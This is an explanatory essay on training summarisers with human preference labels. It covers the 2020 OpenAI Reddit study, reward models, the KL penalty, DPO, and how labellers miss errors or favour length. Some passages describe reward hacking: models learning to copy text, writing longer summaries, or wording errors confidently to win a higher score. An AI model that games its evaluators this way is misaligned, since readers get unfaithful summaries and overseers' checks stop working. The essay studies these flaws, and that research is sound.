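# The limits of training summarisers on human preference labels

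## How a summariser is trained on human preference labels

An automatic summariser is a program that shortens a text while keeping its important content. Present-day summarisers are language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Such a model needs a target to train towards, but nobody can write down a formula for a good summary. Developers can instead pay labellers to read a text and two summaries of it, and record which summary each labeller thinks is better. Each of these records is a preference label. With tens of thousands of labels, developers can train the summariser to write summaries that the labellers would probably have chosen.

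The general technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts summarisation among its early breakthroughs, before ChatGPT made it famous. He is referring to an OpenAI experiment described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. Their procedure is still the clearest example, partly because they published the data and most of the settings.

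### The posts and the people

An alternative to using preference labels is to collect summaries that people have written and train a model to imitate them, which produces a supervised summariser. Stiennon and colleagues saw two problems with this method. It doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym, since both depart from the human text. It also trains the model to copy bad human summaries along with good ones. They still began with a supervised summariser, because the later steps need a model that can already write a passable summary.

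Reddit suited the researchers because people who write long posts there often add a short summary under the heading "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). They started with about three million such posts and removed duplicates, posts from forums that outsiders would struggle to follow, and posts on subjects such as suicide. They kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to minimise the effect of length on the comparisons. This left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of which were about relationships. The poster's own TL;DR served as the reference summary, the human-written version with which the researchers would compare all other summaries.

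According to OpenAI's plain-language account of the project, about 80 contractors did the labelling, for an hourly wage that didn't depend on how many summaries they evaluated. New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of examples, sometimes with immediate feedback on which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and dismissed the weakest during the project. For each comparison, a labeller first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they seemed to mean, which revealed ambiguities that a reader of the post would have overlooked. The labeller then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence that one was better than the other.

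The written instructions defined a good summary as a shorter text with the essence of the original. They listed six criteria: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Labellers were to give more weight to those nearer the top, with no fixed rule for trading one against another. Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired labellers because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. On the subset the researchers had labelled most heavily, labellers picked the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time and two researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

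The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons. Most were labelled by only one person, because the researchers preferred more comparisons to more opinions on each. The summaries included the reference summaries and the output of supervised summarisers and successive versions of the summariser under training. According to the study's appendix, a little over half of the labels compare a summary from one of two early supervised summarisers with either another summary from the same model or the reference summary. The public data has a different total. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), who publicly rebuilt the whole procedure in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained on 92,858 comparisons from the public training file and found summaries in it as long as 169 tokens.

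### From choices to a score

Labellers cannot judge every draft the summariser produces in training, which in this study meant a million drafts, so a second model, the reward model, scores them instead. It takes a post and a summary and outputs a single number. Stiennon and colleagues built it from the supervised summariser by adding a final layer that outputs a number instead of words.

A link is needed between scores, which are numbers, and labels, which are choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. Write r(x, y) for the score of summary y for post x. The probability that a labeller prefers summary A to summary B is then

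```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))
```

If summaries A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is 50%. If A scores 0.85 higher, the chance is 1/(1 + exp(−0.85)), or about 70%. If A scores 2 points higher, it is 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the labels. For each comparison the reward model pays a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

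```
loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ),   where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))
```

Suppose the reward model scores summary A 0.85 higher than summary B. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.70, about 0.36. If the labeller chose B, it is −log 0.30, about 1.2, and the training step reduces or reverses A's lead. Over many comparisons in which 70 labellers in 100 choose A, the average loss is smallest when A's lead is 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% probability of choosing A. A split among labellers therefore becomes a small lead for the majority's choice. From each label, the loss uses only which summary was chosen, not the nine-point confidence rating or the labeller's reason.

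The formula also uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every summary of a given post changes no probability, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Scores therefore have no natural zero. The OpenAI researchers set one by shifting the scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0, but a high score still means that labellers would probably prefer that summary to the others, and a poor summary can score highly if the rest are worse.

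### Training the summariser against the score

The last step is reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and reward. The summariser starts as a copy of the supervised one. It writes a summary of a post, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then slightly changes the summariser's internal settings to make summaries that score better than expected more probable and the others less probable. The summariser gets a single reward for the whole summary, with no indication of which words affected the score. This stage doesn't need reference summaries, so the researchers could use a larger pool of 287,790 posts, less about 5% held back for testing.

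Left to itself this process would chase the score wherever it led, including into kinds of text on which the reward model had no training. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a cost for moving away from the starting point:

```
reward = r(x, y) − β · log[ p_trained(y | x) / p_start(y | x) ]
```

Here p_start(y | x) is the probability that the supervised summariser writes summary y for post x, and p_trained(y | x) is the same probability for the model in training. The second term is called the KL penalty because the average of its log-ratio over the summaries the trained model writes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number β sets the size of the penalty and was 0.05 in the main experiments. If the trained model has become 100 times as likely as the supervised one to write a certain summary, the log-ratio is log 100, or about 4.6, and the penalty lowers that summary's score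 by 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.23 points.

The penalty is small, and the finished models had moved a long way from their starting points. The average log-ratio was 18.0 for the model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size) and 14.0 for the one with 6.7 billion. A log-ratio of 18 means that the trained model is some 66 million times as likely as its starting point to produce that exact summary. For a summary of 45 tokens, that is a factor of about 1.5 per token, multiplied across all the tokens. The penalty also discourages the model from settling on one stock phrasing. Even so, when the researchers trained much harder against an earlier reward model, labellers' opinion of the summaries eventually fell.

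One can write down what the ideal summariser would be, if training solved the problem perfectly. Rafailov and colleagues give the result:

```
p_best(y | x) = p_start(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)
```

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that post add up to one. The ideal summariser multiplies the starting probability of each summary by an exponential of the summary's score. A summary that the starting model would almost never write stays rare unless its score is high enough to compensate.

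Dividing by a small β pushes the summariser towards almost always writing what a modest majority of labellers prefer. If the supervised model writes two summaries equally often and their scores differ by 0.85, labellers would split about 70 to 30 between them. With β at 1, the ideal summariser would reproduce that split. With β at 0.05, the ratio becomes exp(0.85/0.05) = exp(17), or about 24 million to one. At the same β, even a score difference of 0.1, which corresponds to labellers splitting 52.5 to 47.5, makes the favourite about seven times as frequent. Real training stops short of the ideal, so these ratios show the direction in which training pushes the summariser rather than how often a finished model would write each summary.

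### What the 2020 summarisers achieved

Stiennon and colleagues tested each model on posts that were not in its training data. Labellers chose between the model's summary and a reference summary by the person who wrote the post, so a 50% win rate would mean they preferred each equally often. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on preference labels won 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised summariser ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on preference labels won about 70% of the time.

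One of the study's examples illustrates the gain. A 20-year-old man asks for advice before his first real date. He will pick the girl up and they will cycle to the beach, and he is nervous about what comes next. In his own TL;DR, he mentions the beach and his fear, and asks what to bring and do. The large supervised summariser produces much the same content without the fear. The version trained on preference labels produces a fuller but also longer summary, which includes the cycling, the request for tips, and the fact that he is both nervous and excited.

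Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reported that the models trained on their preferences came to write summaries close to the length limit. When the researchers corrected for length statistically, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate fell from 70% to 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its advantage over the supervised summariser of the same size. Labellers also separately rated summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage (how much of the post's important information they contained) and overall quality. The models trained on preference labels scored higher on all four, especially coverage. The larger one scored 7 overall on 45% of its summaries, against 23% for the reference summaries and 20% for the supervised model. It also summarised news articles well, without any training on news summaries.

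These effects are large, but they were measured against TL;DRs that Reddit users write quickly and without pay, and OpenAI did not claim to have reached human level by beating them. The supervised summarisers learned only from those TL;DRs, while the others also drew on thousands of hours of paid, supervised labelling. A fairer comparison would have spent the same money on having people write excellent summaries and trained a supervised model on those, but Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford it. The 61% and 43% therefore show that preference labels added a great deal to what models could learn from Reddit's summaries, but not whether labelling is a better use of labellers' time than writing. The judges were also the project's own labellers, whom the researchers had trained to share their idea of a good summary.

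Huang and colleagues ran the procedure on a different family of models, at three sizes, and also found that win rates rose with model size. They used a language model, GPT-3.5, as the judge, so their results are stronger evidence that the procedure works than of what people like.

### How training has changed since

The separate reward model and the trial-and-reward stage are now optional. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to rearrange the formula for the ideal summariser to eliminate the score, and then train the summariser directly on the preference labels. Their method, known as DPO, has the same target and relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption about how people choose, so most questions about what the labels mean apply equally to it.

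A bigger change is that someone who wants a summary today will probably ask a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, which developers train for many other tasks too. Lambert describes RLHF as now one component of "post-training", the collection of methods that turn a raw language model into an assistant. In Tülu 3, a fully published training recipe, the model first learns to imitate about a million example answers, most of them written by other models. It then trains on about a million preference pairs, and finally on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematical ones. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how developers have also turned to rubrics for open-ended tasks. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria that another language model checks one by one, with the results combined into a single reward.

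Human preference labels are still used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, an assistant released that July, mentions paid workers who help through "preference selection". It also describes synthetic data from other models, and post-training towards the values in a document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, among other ingredients. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI mentions material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate, and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers. None of these descriptions gives the proportions, and Lambert notes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training.

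This limits what one can conclude from a fault in an assistant's summaries. If an assistant leaves out a study's caveats, the omission might come from labellers who liked clean statements, but it might equally come from the web text on which the model first trained, the example answers, or an automatic judge with the same preference. Finding the fault shows only that it survived a training process that relied partly on preference labels. To show that the labels caused it, one has to compare models that differ in the labels and little else. The researchers could do this in 2020 by comparing each trained summariser with the supervised one it had started from.

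### From preferred to useful

What the method delivers directly is a summariser whose output labellers tend to choose. Developers and their customers usually want something more, namely a summariser that serves the people who read its summaries in place of the original text. OpenAI was careful on this point in 2020, and wrote that its method could optimise for a well-defined notion of good behaviour but was no way of determining what that behaviour should be. To get from "labellers preferred these summaries" to "this summariser serves its readers", one has to accept five premises:

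1. The choice reflects quality. When a labeller prefers one summary to another, the preferred one really is better in the ways that matter, including whether the source text supports everything in it.
2. The labellers' judgement can stand for the readers'. What some 80 contractors learned to prefer, under instructions from a handful of researchers, is close enough to what the eventual readers would want.
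3. The reward model keeps tracking that judgement during training, even as the summariser moves towards summaries unlike those that the labellers compared.
4. The judgement carries to other texts. Preferences about short Reddit posts hold good for a news report or a medical paper.
5. Readers use summaries as the labellers assumed. In 2020 the researchers judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys a post to someone who cannot see the post, and a reader might instead want it for deciding whether to open the original, or as grounds for a decision.

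## One choice between summaries, several kinds of quality

One summary can be better than another in some ways and worse in others, and a preference label doesn't record which difference decided the choice. Assuming that the preferred summary is better therefore treats quality as a single thing. The qualities that come up most often are coverage, faithfulness, coherence and concision. A summary is faithful if the source text supports everything in it, coherent if it is easy to understand on its own, and concise if it leaves out whatever isn't important.

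*FineSurE* (2024), a method for grading summaries with a language model, turns three of these into percentages. The model works from a list of key facts, which are short sentences that each contain one important piece of information from the source:

```
faithfulness = faithful summary sentences / all summary sentences
coverage     = key facts included / all key facts
concision    = summary sentences that match a key fact / all summary sentences
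```

A text has eight key facts, and a summary of it has four sentences. All four sentences are true, so faithfulness is 100%. Three of them match key facts, so concision is 75%. Together they include four of the eight key facts, so coverage is 50%. Adding a fifth sentence with two more key facts and one invented detail lowers faithfulness to 80% but raises concision to 80% and coverage to 75%. A labeller who compares the two versions has to pick one, and a label favouring the longer version doesn't show whether they liked the extra facts or missed the invented detail.

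### The wedding-dress comparison

Stiennon and colleagues published a real case of this kind. An engaged woman writes that her mother left when she was 14. She is going wedding dress shopping on Friday and fears she will cry about not having a mother. Her future mother-in-law is coming along, and she doesn't want to seem ungrateful. The friend she wants as maid of honour lives out of state and has little time, and her sister, whom she isn't close to, feels entitled to the role.

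In summary A, the writer of the post doubts whether to try on wedding dresses and whether her bridal party can get things done. The only point in summary B is that she thinks she will "turn into a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers judged A inaccurate because she never says she doubts whether to try on dresses. They judged B entirely accurate but thought it missed the essence of the post. Four labellers chose A and three chose B.

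The researchers picked this example from ten closely split comparisons because it illustrated the trade-off, so it isn't evidence of how common such cases are. Disagreement in general was common, though, as labellers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data.

Several explanations fit the vote. All seven labellers may have noticed A's error, and four may have decided that the gist mattered more. Or all seven may have put faithfulness first, and four may have missed the error. Some may have thought B was less faithful, because it turns the woman's worry into a prediction. The remedy depends on the explanation. If labellers missed the error, they need more time or help with checking. If they saw it and didn't mind, the developers have to decide whether they agree.

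The written instructions don't settle which summary should have won. They ranked accuracy third, below essence and clarity, so the four who chose A could point to the ranking. The other three could answer that the researchers had defined essence as how well a summary represents the post, and that a summary which misstates the writer's feelings represents it poorly. The researchers told labellers that they would learn how to trade one criterion against another "through practice and feedback". In effect, the researchers conveyed the relative weights of the criteria by correcting individual labels, without writing the weights down.

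### What a reward model can learn from seven votes

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score difference that best fits four votes to three is log(4/3), or about 0.29 in favour of A. This is weak evidence of a real preference, since seven coin tosses would split four to three, one way or the other, 55% of the time. If only one labeller had judged the pair, as was usual, the reward model would have received only an "A" or a "B", depending on who got the task.

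Training would still magnify a nearly even split over which fault is worse. If the supervised summariser wrote A and B equally often, the ideal summariser at the study's penalty setting would write A about 315 times as often as B, so it would nearly always commit A's fault rather than B's.

A reward model recovers some of what each label leaves out because it learns from many posts. Among tens of thousands of comparisons, some pairs will differ mainly in faithfulness and others mainly in coverage. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward models had learned to penalise certain errors. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, it preferred the edited version 83% of the time, compared with 84% for human judges.

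What remains hard to learn is why an error counts for as much or as little as it does. Suppose, for simplicity, that the score is a weighted sum:

```
A's lead = w_coverage · (A's advantage in coverage) − w_faithfulness · (B's advantage in faithfulness)
```

If both advantages are 0.5, the wedding-dress votes imply only that w_coverage exceeds w_faithfulness by about 0.58. Weights of 1.58 and 1 fit as well as weights of 10.58 and 10. Other comparisons can narrow down the weights, but only to those that labellers' choices imply. A labeller who cares a great deal about errors but notices half of them will choose much the same summaries as one who notices them all and cares half as much. More labels of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these two labellers.

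OpenAI had met this problem in an earlier experiment. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained summarisers on 60,000 human choices and got models that mostly copied. In the summaries of Reddit posts, 71% of sentences were copied whole from the post, and labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones on 96% of posts. One explanation the researchers offered was that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and they had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. They checked 30 of the Reddit summaries themselves and found 26 accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a supervised model. But they thought accuracy could not explain why labellers so strongly preferred copied text to human summaries. They suspected that some labellers were looking for copied sentences because that is quicker than checking the content.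 The labellers' choices alone are not enough to tell how much each explanation contributed.

### Coverage and length

Stiennon and colleagues report that when labellers rated each quality separately, models' overall scores correlated strongly with their coverage scores, for both Reddit posts and news articles. This suggests that coverage strongly influenced labellers' choices, but the correlation is between models' scores, and the same people gave both ratings. Coherence can explain little of the difference in overall scores, because every model scored highly on it.

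Covering more of the source takes more words, so a preference for coverage looks much like a preference for length. The preference for length was weak in any single comparison. When both summaries came from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, labellers chose the longer one 57% of the time. But the preference was consistent enough for training to amplify it.

To estimate how much length had helped the trained models, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the labellers' choices:

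```
P(A preferred to B) = σ( q_A − q_B + g · log(length of A / length of B) )
```

Here q_A and q_B measure how strongly labellers favour the summarisers that wrote A and B, and g measures how much they favour length. Setting the last term to zero gives the win rate expected if both summaries were equally long. This calculation lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate from 70% to 65%.

Whether 65% or 70% is the fairer figure depends on why labellers liked longer summaries. The correction for length removes the effect of everything that came with the extra words, including extra facts. So 65% understates the improvement if labellers wanted those facts, while 70% overstates it if they were impressed by length itself.

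Ratings of news summaries suggest that labellers rewarded what the extra text contained rather than length itself. An extra 100 characters was associated with a rise on the seven-point quality scale of 0.87 points for the larger model trained on preference labels, 0.38 for the supervised model of the same size, also trained on Reddit, and 0.14 for the much longer human-written summaries. If labellers had simply liked length, the three rises should have been about equal. However, longer and shorter summaries may also have differed in other ways.

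The taste for length also made sense in the setting. No summary could exceed 48 tokens, so even the longest took seconds to read, and concision was fifth of the six criteria. But labellers had to read the whole post anyway, so a shorter summary saved them little. Someone skimming forty summaries to decide which posts to open is in a different position. Stiennon and colleagues themselves call the trade-off between length and coverage "an arbitrary decision". The labels therefore record a reasonable taste under a tight limit, and they are poor evidence of how long summaries should be elsewhere. (The reward model favoured length more than the labellers did, which is a separate fault.)

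### Asking for more than a choice

One remedy is to ask labellers for ratings, which can in principle convey more than a choice. Ziegler and colleagues first tried a scale from 1 to 10, but abandoned it because good labellers used it differently from one another and scores drifted as labellers got used to the improving model. If most scores were 7 or 8, a careless worker could also escape detection by giving similar ones.

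Choosing the best of several flawed summaries forces labellers to decide which flaw is worst, and the researchers themselves agreed on the best of four only about 60% of the time. They proposed instead asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary or suggest a correction. Two people who disagree about which flaw is worst may still agree that both flaws are real.

The wedding-dress case shows how this could help. One labeller might object that A wrongly says the woman doubts whether to try on dresses, and another that B leaves out her mother and the bridal party. Both could be right, but in the vote they had to choose between the two faults. A labeller asked to correct A could instead replace the doubt with her fear of crying, which would make the summary faithful while keeping it short and covering just as much.

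Correcting summaries or scoring them in detail takes more work than choosing between them. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, cite a cost of more than $30,000 for detailed human feedback on 2,025 summaries, or about $15 each. They instead collected feedback from a language model on 125,000 document-summary pairs from seven domains, including news, medical papers and meetings. They then trained copies of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on different kinds of feedback and had human evaluators check the results on a small sample.

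Scoring each quality separately made almost no difference by itself. The summariser trained with one overall score from 1 to 5 averaged 0.820 in the human evaluation of faithfulness, coverage and concision, and the one trained with a separate 1-to-5 score for each quality averaged 0.819. The average rose to 0.879 when the judge went through the summary sentence by sentence and checked it against a list of key facts. Song and colleagues suggest that the summariser had mostly learned from the coarse scores to prefer the output of large language models to that of older systems, regardless of its faults.

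*ReFeed* (2025) uses such detailed feedback in a way closer to the 2019 proposal. A language model checks each sentence of a draft for faithfulness, and checks the draft's coverage and concision against the key facts. The results then guide a revision of the draft.

### Setting the weights

Song and colleagues also trained summarisers on one quality at a time. The table gives these summarisers' automated scores. The two right-hand columns average the three qualities, the first with equal weights and the second with coverage counted twice.

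| Training target | Faithfulness | Coverage | Concision | Equal average | Coverage counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.632 | 0.620 |
| Faithfulness | 0.942 | 0.577 | 0.686 | 0.735 | 0.696 |
| Coverage | 0.846 | 0.640 | 0.438 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| Concision | 0.877 | 0.493 | 0.892 | 0.754 | 0.689 |
| All three, equally weighted | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.735 | 0.705 |

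Training for coverage slightly lowered both faithfulness and concision, and training for concision lowered coverage by nine points. When the three qualities are weighted equally, the summariser trained for concision ranks first, although its summaries include fewer than half of the key facts. If coverage counts twice, it drops to third and the summariser trained on all three qualities ranks first. Both rankings use the same measurements, so the measurements can't show which weighting to use.

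The weights also affect training directly, because Song and colleagues used DPO, which needs pairs of chosen and rejected summaries. To form these pairs, they averaged the three scores with equal weight and counted a summary as "chosen" if its average reached 80%. A summary with 90% for coverage, 90% for concision and 60% for faithfulness would qualify, even though two in five of its sentences were unfaithful to the source. Despite the detailed feedback, the summariser learns only which summary in each pair was chosen. The researchers acknowledge that equal weights may not be the best solution.

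Later work combines the scores in other ways, each reflecting a different judgement about what matters. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) first gives more weight to whichever rewards vary least, a statistical rule unrelated to readers' needs. It then doubles the weight on covering the right topics, a factor the developers chose by performance on a development set. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) replaces the weighted sum with a measure similar to multiplying the scores. Two scores of 0.5 multiply to 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 multiply to 0.09, so the rule favours balanced summaries. That suits a general reader, but not one who would give up much coverage to avoid a single error. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) rewards a dialogue summariser for key information, faithfulness and concision together, which raises the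 same question of how much each should count.

Another option is to let the user decide. Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, point out that a summary scoring 0.9 for coverage and 0.1 for concision has the same total as one with the scores reversed, or one with 0.5 for each. They trained summarisers to respond to a request for more coverage, more concision or a balance. When the user asks for coverage, the score used to rank summaries in training becomes

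```
score = coverage + concision − δ · (concision − coverage)
      = (1 + δ) · coverage + (1 − δ) · concision
```

With δ at 0.5, coverage counts three times as much as concision, and the three summaries score 1.4, 0.6 and 1.0. In a small test with 60 pairs of summaries in all, five human evaluators judged which summary in each pair was more complete. The two summaries had the same number of sentences, and on average the evaluators' judgements matched the request 85% of the time. By contrast, the summariser that Song and colleagues had released stayed concise even when the prompt asked for coverage.

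This moves part of the decision to the person who will read the summary, who is better placed to make it than a labeller. But the user chooses only the direction, while the developers choose δ, which sets how much concision a summary may lose when the user asks for coverage. The developers also choose which qualities to score and how to draw up the list of key facts. A summary's coverage score depends, even before it is weighted, on whether the bride's missing mother counts as one key fact, as three, or as background.

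## Factual errors that labellers overlook

A labeller who prefers a summary containing an error may have noticed the error and decided that the summary's other qualities outweighed it, or may have missed it entirely. The votes on the wedding-dress summaries don't show which happened, and new instructions about what to prioritise would help only if the labellers had noticed the error.

Researchers can better estimate how often people overlook errors by asking them directly whether a text contains one, then comparing their answers with a more careful check. Someone who answers "no" where the careful check finds an error probably missed it, since the question didn't ask them to weigh the error against the text's other qualities. Most of the source texts in these studies are short enough for a labeller to check in a few minutes.

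### Copied sentences

In a 2019 OpenAI experiment, summarisers learned to copy, which gave the researchers reason to doubt that labellers were checking content at all. Ziegler and colleagues trained one summariser on Reddit posts and another on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, starting both from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Labellers working through Scale AI saw four summaries of a text and picked the best. In the final comparisons, three labellers judged the summaries of each of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided. The researchers also checked 30 summaries of each kind for accuracy themselves.

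| Result for the summariser trained on human choices | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences copied whole from the text | 71% | 98% |
| Preferred to the reference summary | 96% | 84% |
| Preferred to the supervised summariser | 97% | 80% |
| Preferred to the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Accurate summaries | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries from the supervised summariser | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

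Much of this is consistent with labellers rewarding copying because it keeps summaries accurate. The starting model sometimes copied, and its copied summaries were accurate, so training reinforced the habit. The supervised summariser paraphrased more but did it badly, often swapping names or combining sentences in ways that changed the meaning. If so, the labels worked as intended, because labellers were choosing accurate summaries over inaccurate ones. The results also fit for another model, which was trained first on reference summaries and then on human choices. It copied only 6% of sentences for Reddit and 30% for news, and its summaries were accurate in 11 of 30 cases for Reddit and 20 of 30 for news. Labellers preferred the copying summariser to it on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles.

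Accuracy explains less about why the reference summaries lost. They lost even to a program that copied the first three sentences, on 97% of posts and 89% of articles. About one in eight Reddit posts opened with a word such as "hi" or "so", which rarely begins the main point. The trained summariser had learned to skip such openings, yet labellers slightly preferred the copying program, which kept them.

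Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were looking for copied sentences instead of checking the content. If so, the quality checks had failed to stop them. Training and labelling ran at the same time, so a labeller who did poor work could have influenced the model before the checks caught them.

The evidence for this suspicion is indirect. The researchers didn't check the reference summaries for accuracy, and they cut each text to 500 tokens, so a reference summary might mention something from the missing part. A labeller who marked it down for that would have been following the instructions, which called a summary bad if it included information that wasn't in the text. But the cut can't fully explain the preference for copied text, because it affects long news articles more than Reddit posts, and the preference was stronger on Reddit.

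Labellers may have judged accuracy by looking for words that matched the source. This shortcut would have rewarded accurate summaries, since a copied sentence usually stays true. It stops working when a summariser rephrases the source, as current ones do. Labellers then have to compare meanings, which takes longer.

### Confident wording

Rephrased text gives labellers other cues to go by, such as how sure it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how this cue affects crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. They prompted five language models to write in different styles, including "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". The crowd workers, who didn't see these prompts, marked whether each of 1,500 outputs contained various kinds of error. The researchers carefully checked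 300 of the outputs themselves. One kind of error was misrepresenting information from the request, which for a summary means being unfaithful to the source. The table gives the share of outputs that each group marked as having this error.

| Style | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No style prompt | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The share of outputs that crowd workers marked as containing factual errors was about three fifths of the researchers' share when the wording was cautious, a third with no style prompt, and less than a seventh when the wording was assertive. The researchers' figures come from about 60 outputs per style, so the difference between 15.2% and 19.3% is only two or three outputs and may be due to chance. The crowd workers' figures come from about five times as many outputs. Both sets of figures combine news summaries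 with product descriptions and how-to guides, so the size of the effect for summaries alone is uncertain.

A simple calculation shows what this could do to a reward model. Suppose summaries A and B are equally good except that A contains an error. Labellers who notice the error choose B, and the rest toss a coin. If a share d of labellers notice, the score difference that best fits their choices is

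```
P(B preferred to A) = d + (1 − d)/2 = (1 + d)/2
B's lead            = log[ (1 + d) / (1 − d) ]
```

If we take the ratios in the table as rough values of d, B's lead is 1.3 when A words the error cautiously, 0.7 when A has no style prompt and 0.3 when A words it assertively. The penalty for the same error shrinks as the wording becomes more confident, so a summariser in training could raise its score by rewording an error instead of removing it. If labellers missed errors at random, they wouldn't create this incentive, because the penalty would be weaker for all errors alike.

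Carelessness alone doesn't explain the crowd workers' mistakes. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a response with one that the same model had written for a different request, and workers correctly rated the misplaced response lower over 97% of the time. But they also marked the misplaced responses as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though moving a response to a different request doesn't add either. The researchers suspect that people first form an overall impression, which then influences how they judge each kind of error.

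More assertive outputs also got higher overall quality scores from a separate group of workers, with a correlation of 0.68. Training on such scores could therefore make models more assertive, but the evidence that it does is preliminary. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere at the same level of quality. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that RLHF was the cause.

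### One bad sentence among several good ones

An overall impression can also hide a single error in an otherwise accurate summary. If each sentence gets a 1 when the source supports it and a 0 when it doesn't, the definition of faithfulness takes the lowest of these values, while an overall impression may be closer to their average:

```
sentence values:   1, 1, 0
minimum:           0        (unfaithful)
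average:           0.67     (mostly faithful)
```

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) argue in *Averaging Bias* that people who label summaries as faithful or unfaithful often judge by something like the average faithfulness of the sentences. Averaging would make errors easier to miss in longer summaries, since one unfaithful sentence in three gives 0.67 and one in six gives 0.83. The faithfulness percentage in FineSurE is also an average, but readers can tell from a score of 80% that one sentence in five failed, which they can't tell from a label of "faithful".

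This is hard to test, because most collections of labelled summaries have one label per summary and none for individual sentences. Zhang and colleagues therefore had five language models judge every sentence in four such collections. They then calculated how well the summary labels correlated with the minimum of the sentence judgements, and how well with the average. If the labels follow the strict definition and a model judges every sentence correctly, the minimum matches the labels exactly and the correlation is 1. The average does slightly worse:

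```
correlation with the average = √[ M · p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1)) ]
```

M is the number of sentences in a summary, and p is the share of all sentences that are faithful. When M is 3 and p is 0.9, the correlation is 0.95.

Real judges make mistakes, and these distort the minimum more than the average, because one false alarm turns the minimum to 0. The researchers therefore calculated how often a model could misjudge a sentence before its mistakes alone would make the average fit the labels better, assuming that mistakes are independent across sentences. They labelled a sample of 492 sentences by hand, leaving out the unclear ones, and found that all five models were accurate enough. A better fit for the average would then mean that the labels don't follow the strict definition.

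In each collection, a researcher also reviewed up to 25 summaries that had a "faithful" label but in which all five models had found an unfaithful sentence.

| Collection | Models for which the average fits better | "Faithful" summaries in which all five models found an error | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
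| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The review confirmed errors in 61 of 78 flagged sentences from 69 summaries. Summaries labelled "faithful" can therefore contain real errors, such as invented content and swapped names, but the sample is too small to estimate how common these errors are.

The two collections with the clearest results are also the least informative about how people judge summaries. Many texts in AggreFact-Other are claims or answers to questions, and 54% of the sentences the researchers sampled from it were too unclear or fragmentary to label. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists HaluEval's annotator as ChatGPT, not people. In the other two collections, the average won for three models out of five, mostly by small margins. Zhang and colleagues answer that averaging can be common even when the margins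 are small. In their simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the average led by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels followed an averaging rule. But the small margins don't show that averaging is common.

Averaging doesn't necessarily mean that labellers missed an error. They might notice a wrong date and still call the summary faithful because the rest is right. Zhang and colleagues think that checking every sentence is demanding and that people fall back on an overall impression, but their data don't record what anyone noticed. The data are also faithfulness labels rather than preferences between summaries. The researchers infer that models trained on such labels may inherit the bias, but they didn't train a model to test this.

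### Errors that aren't there

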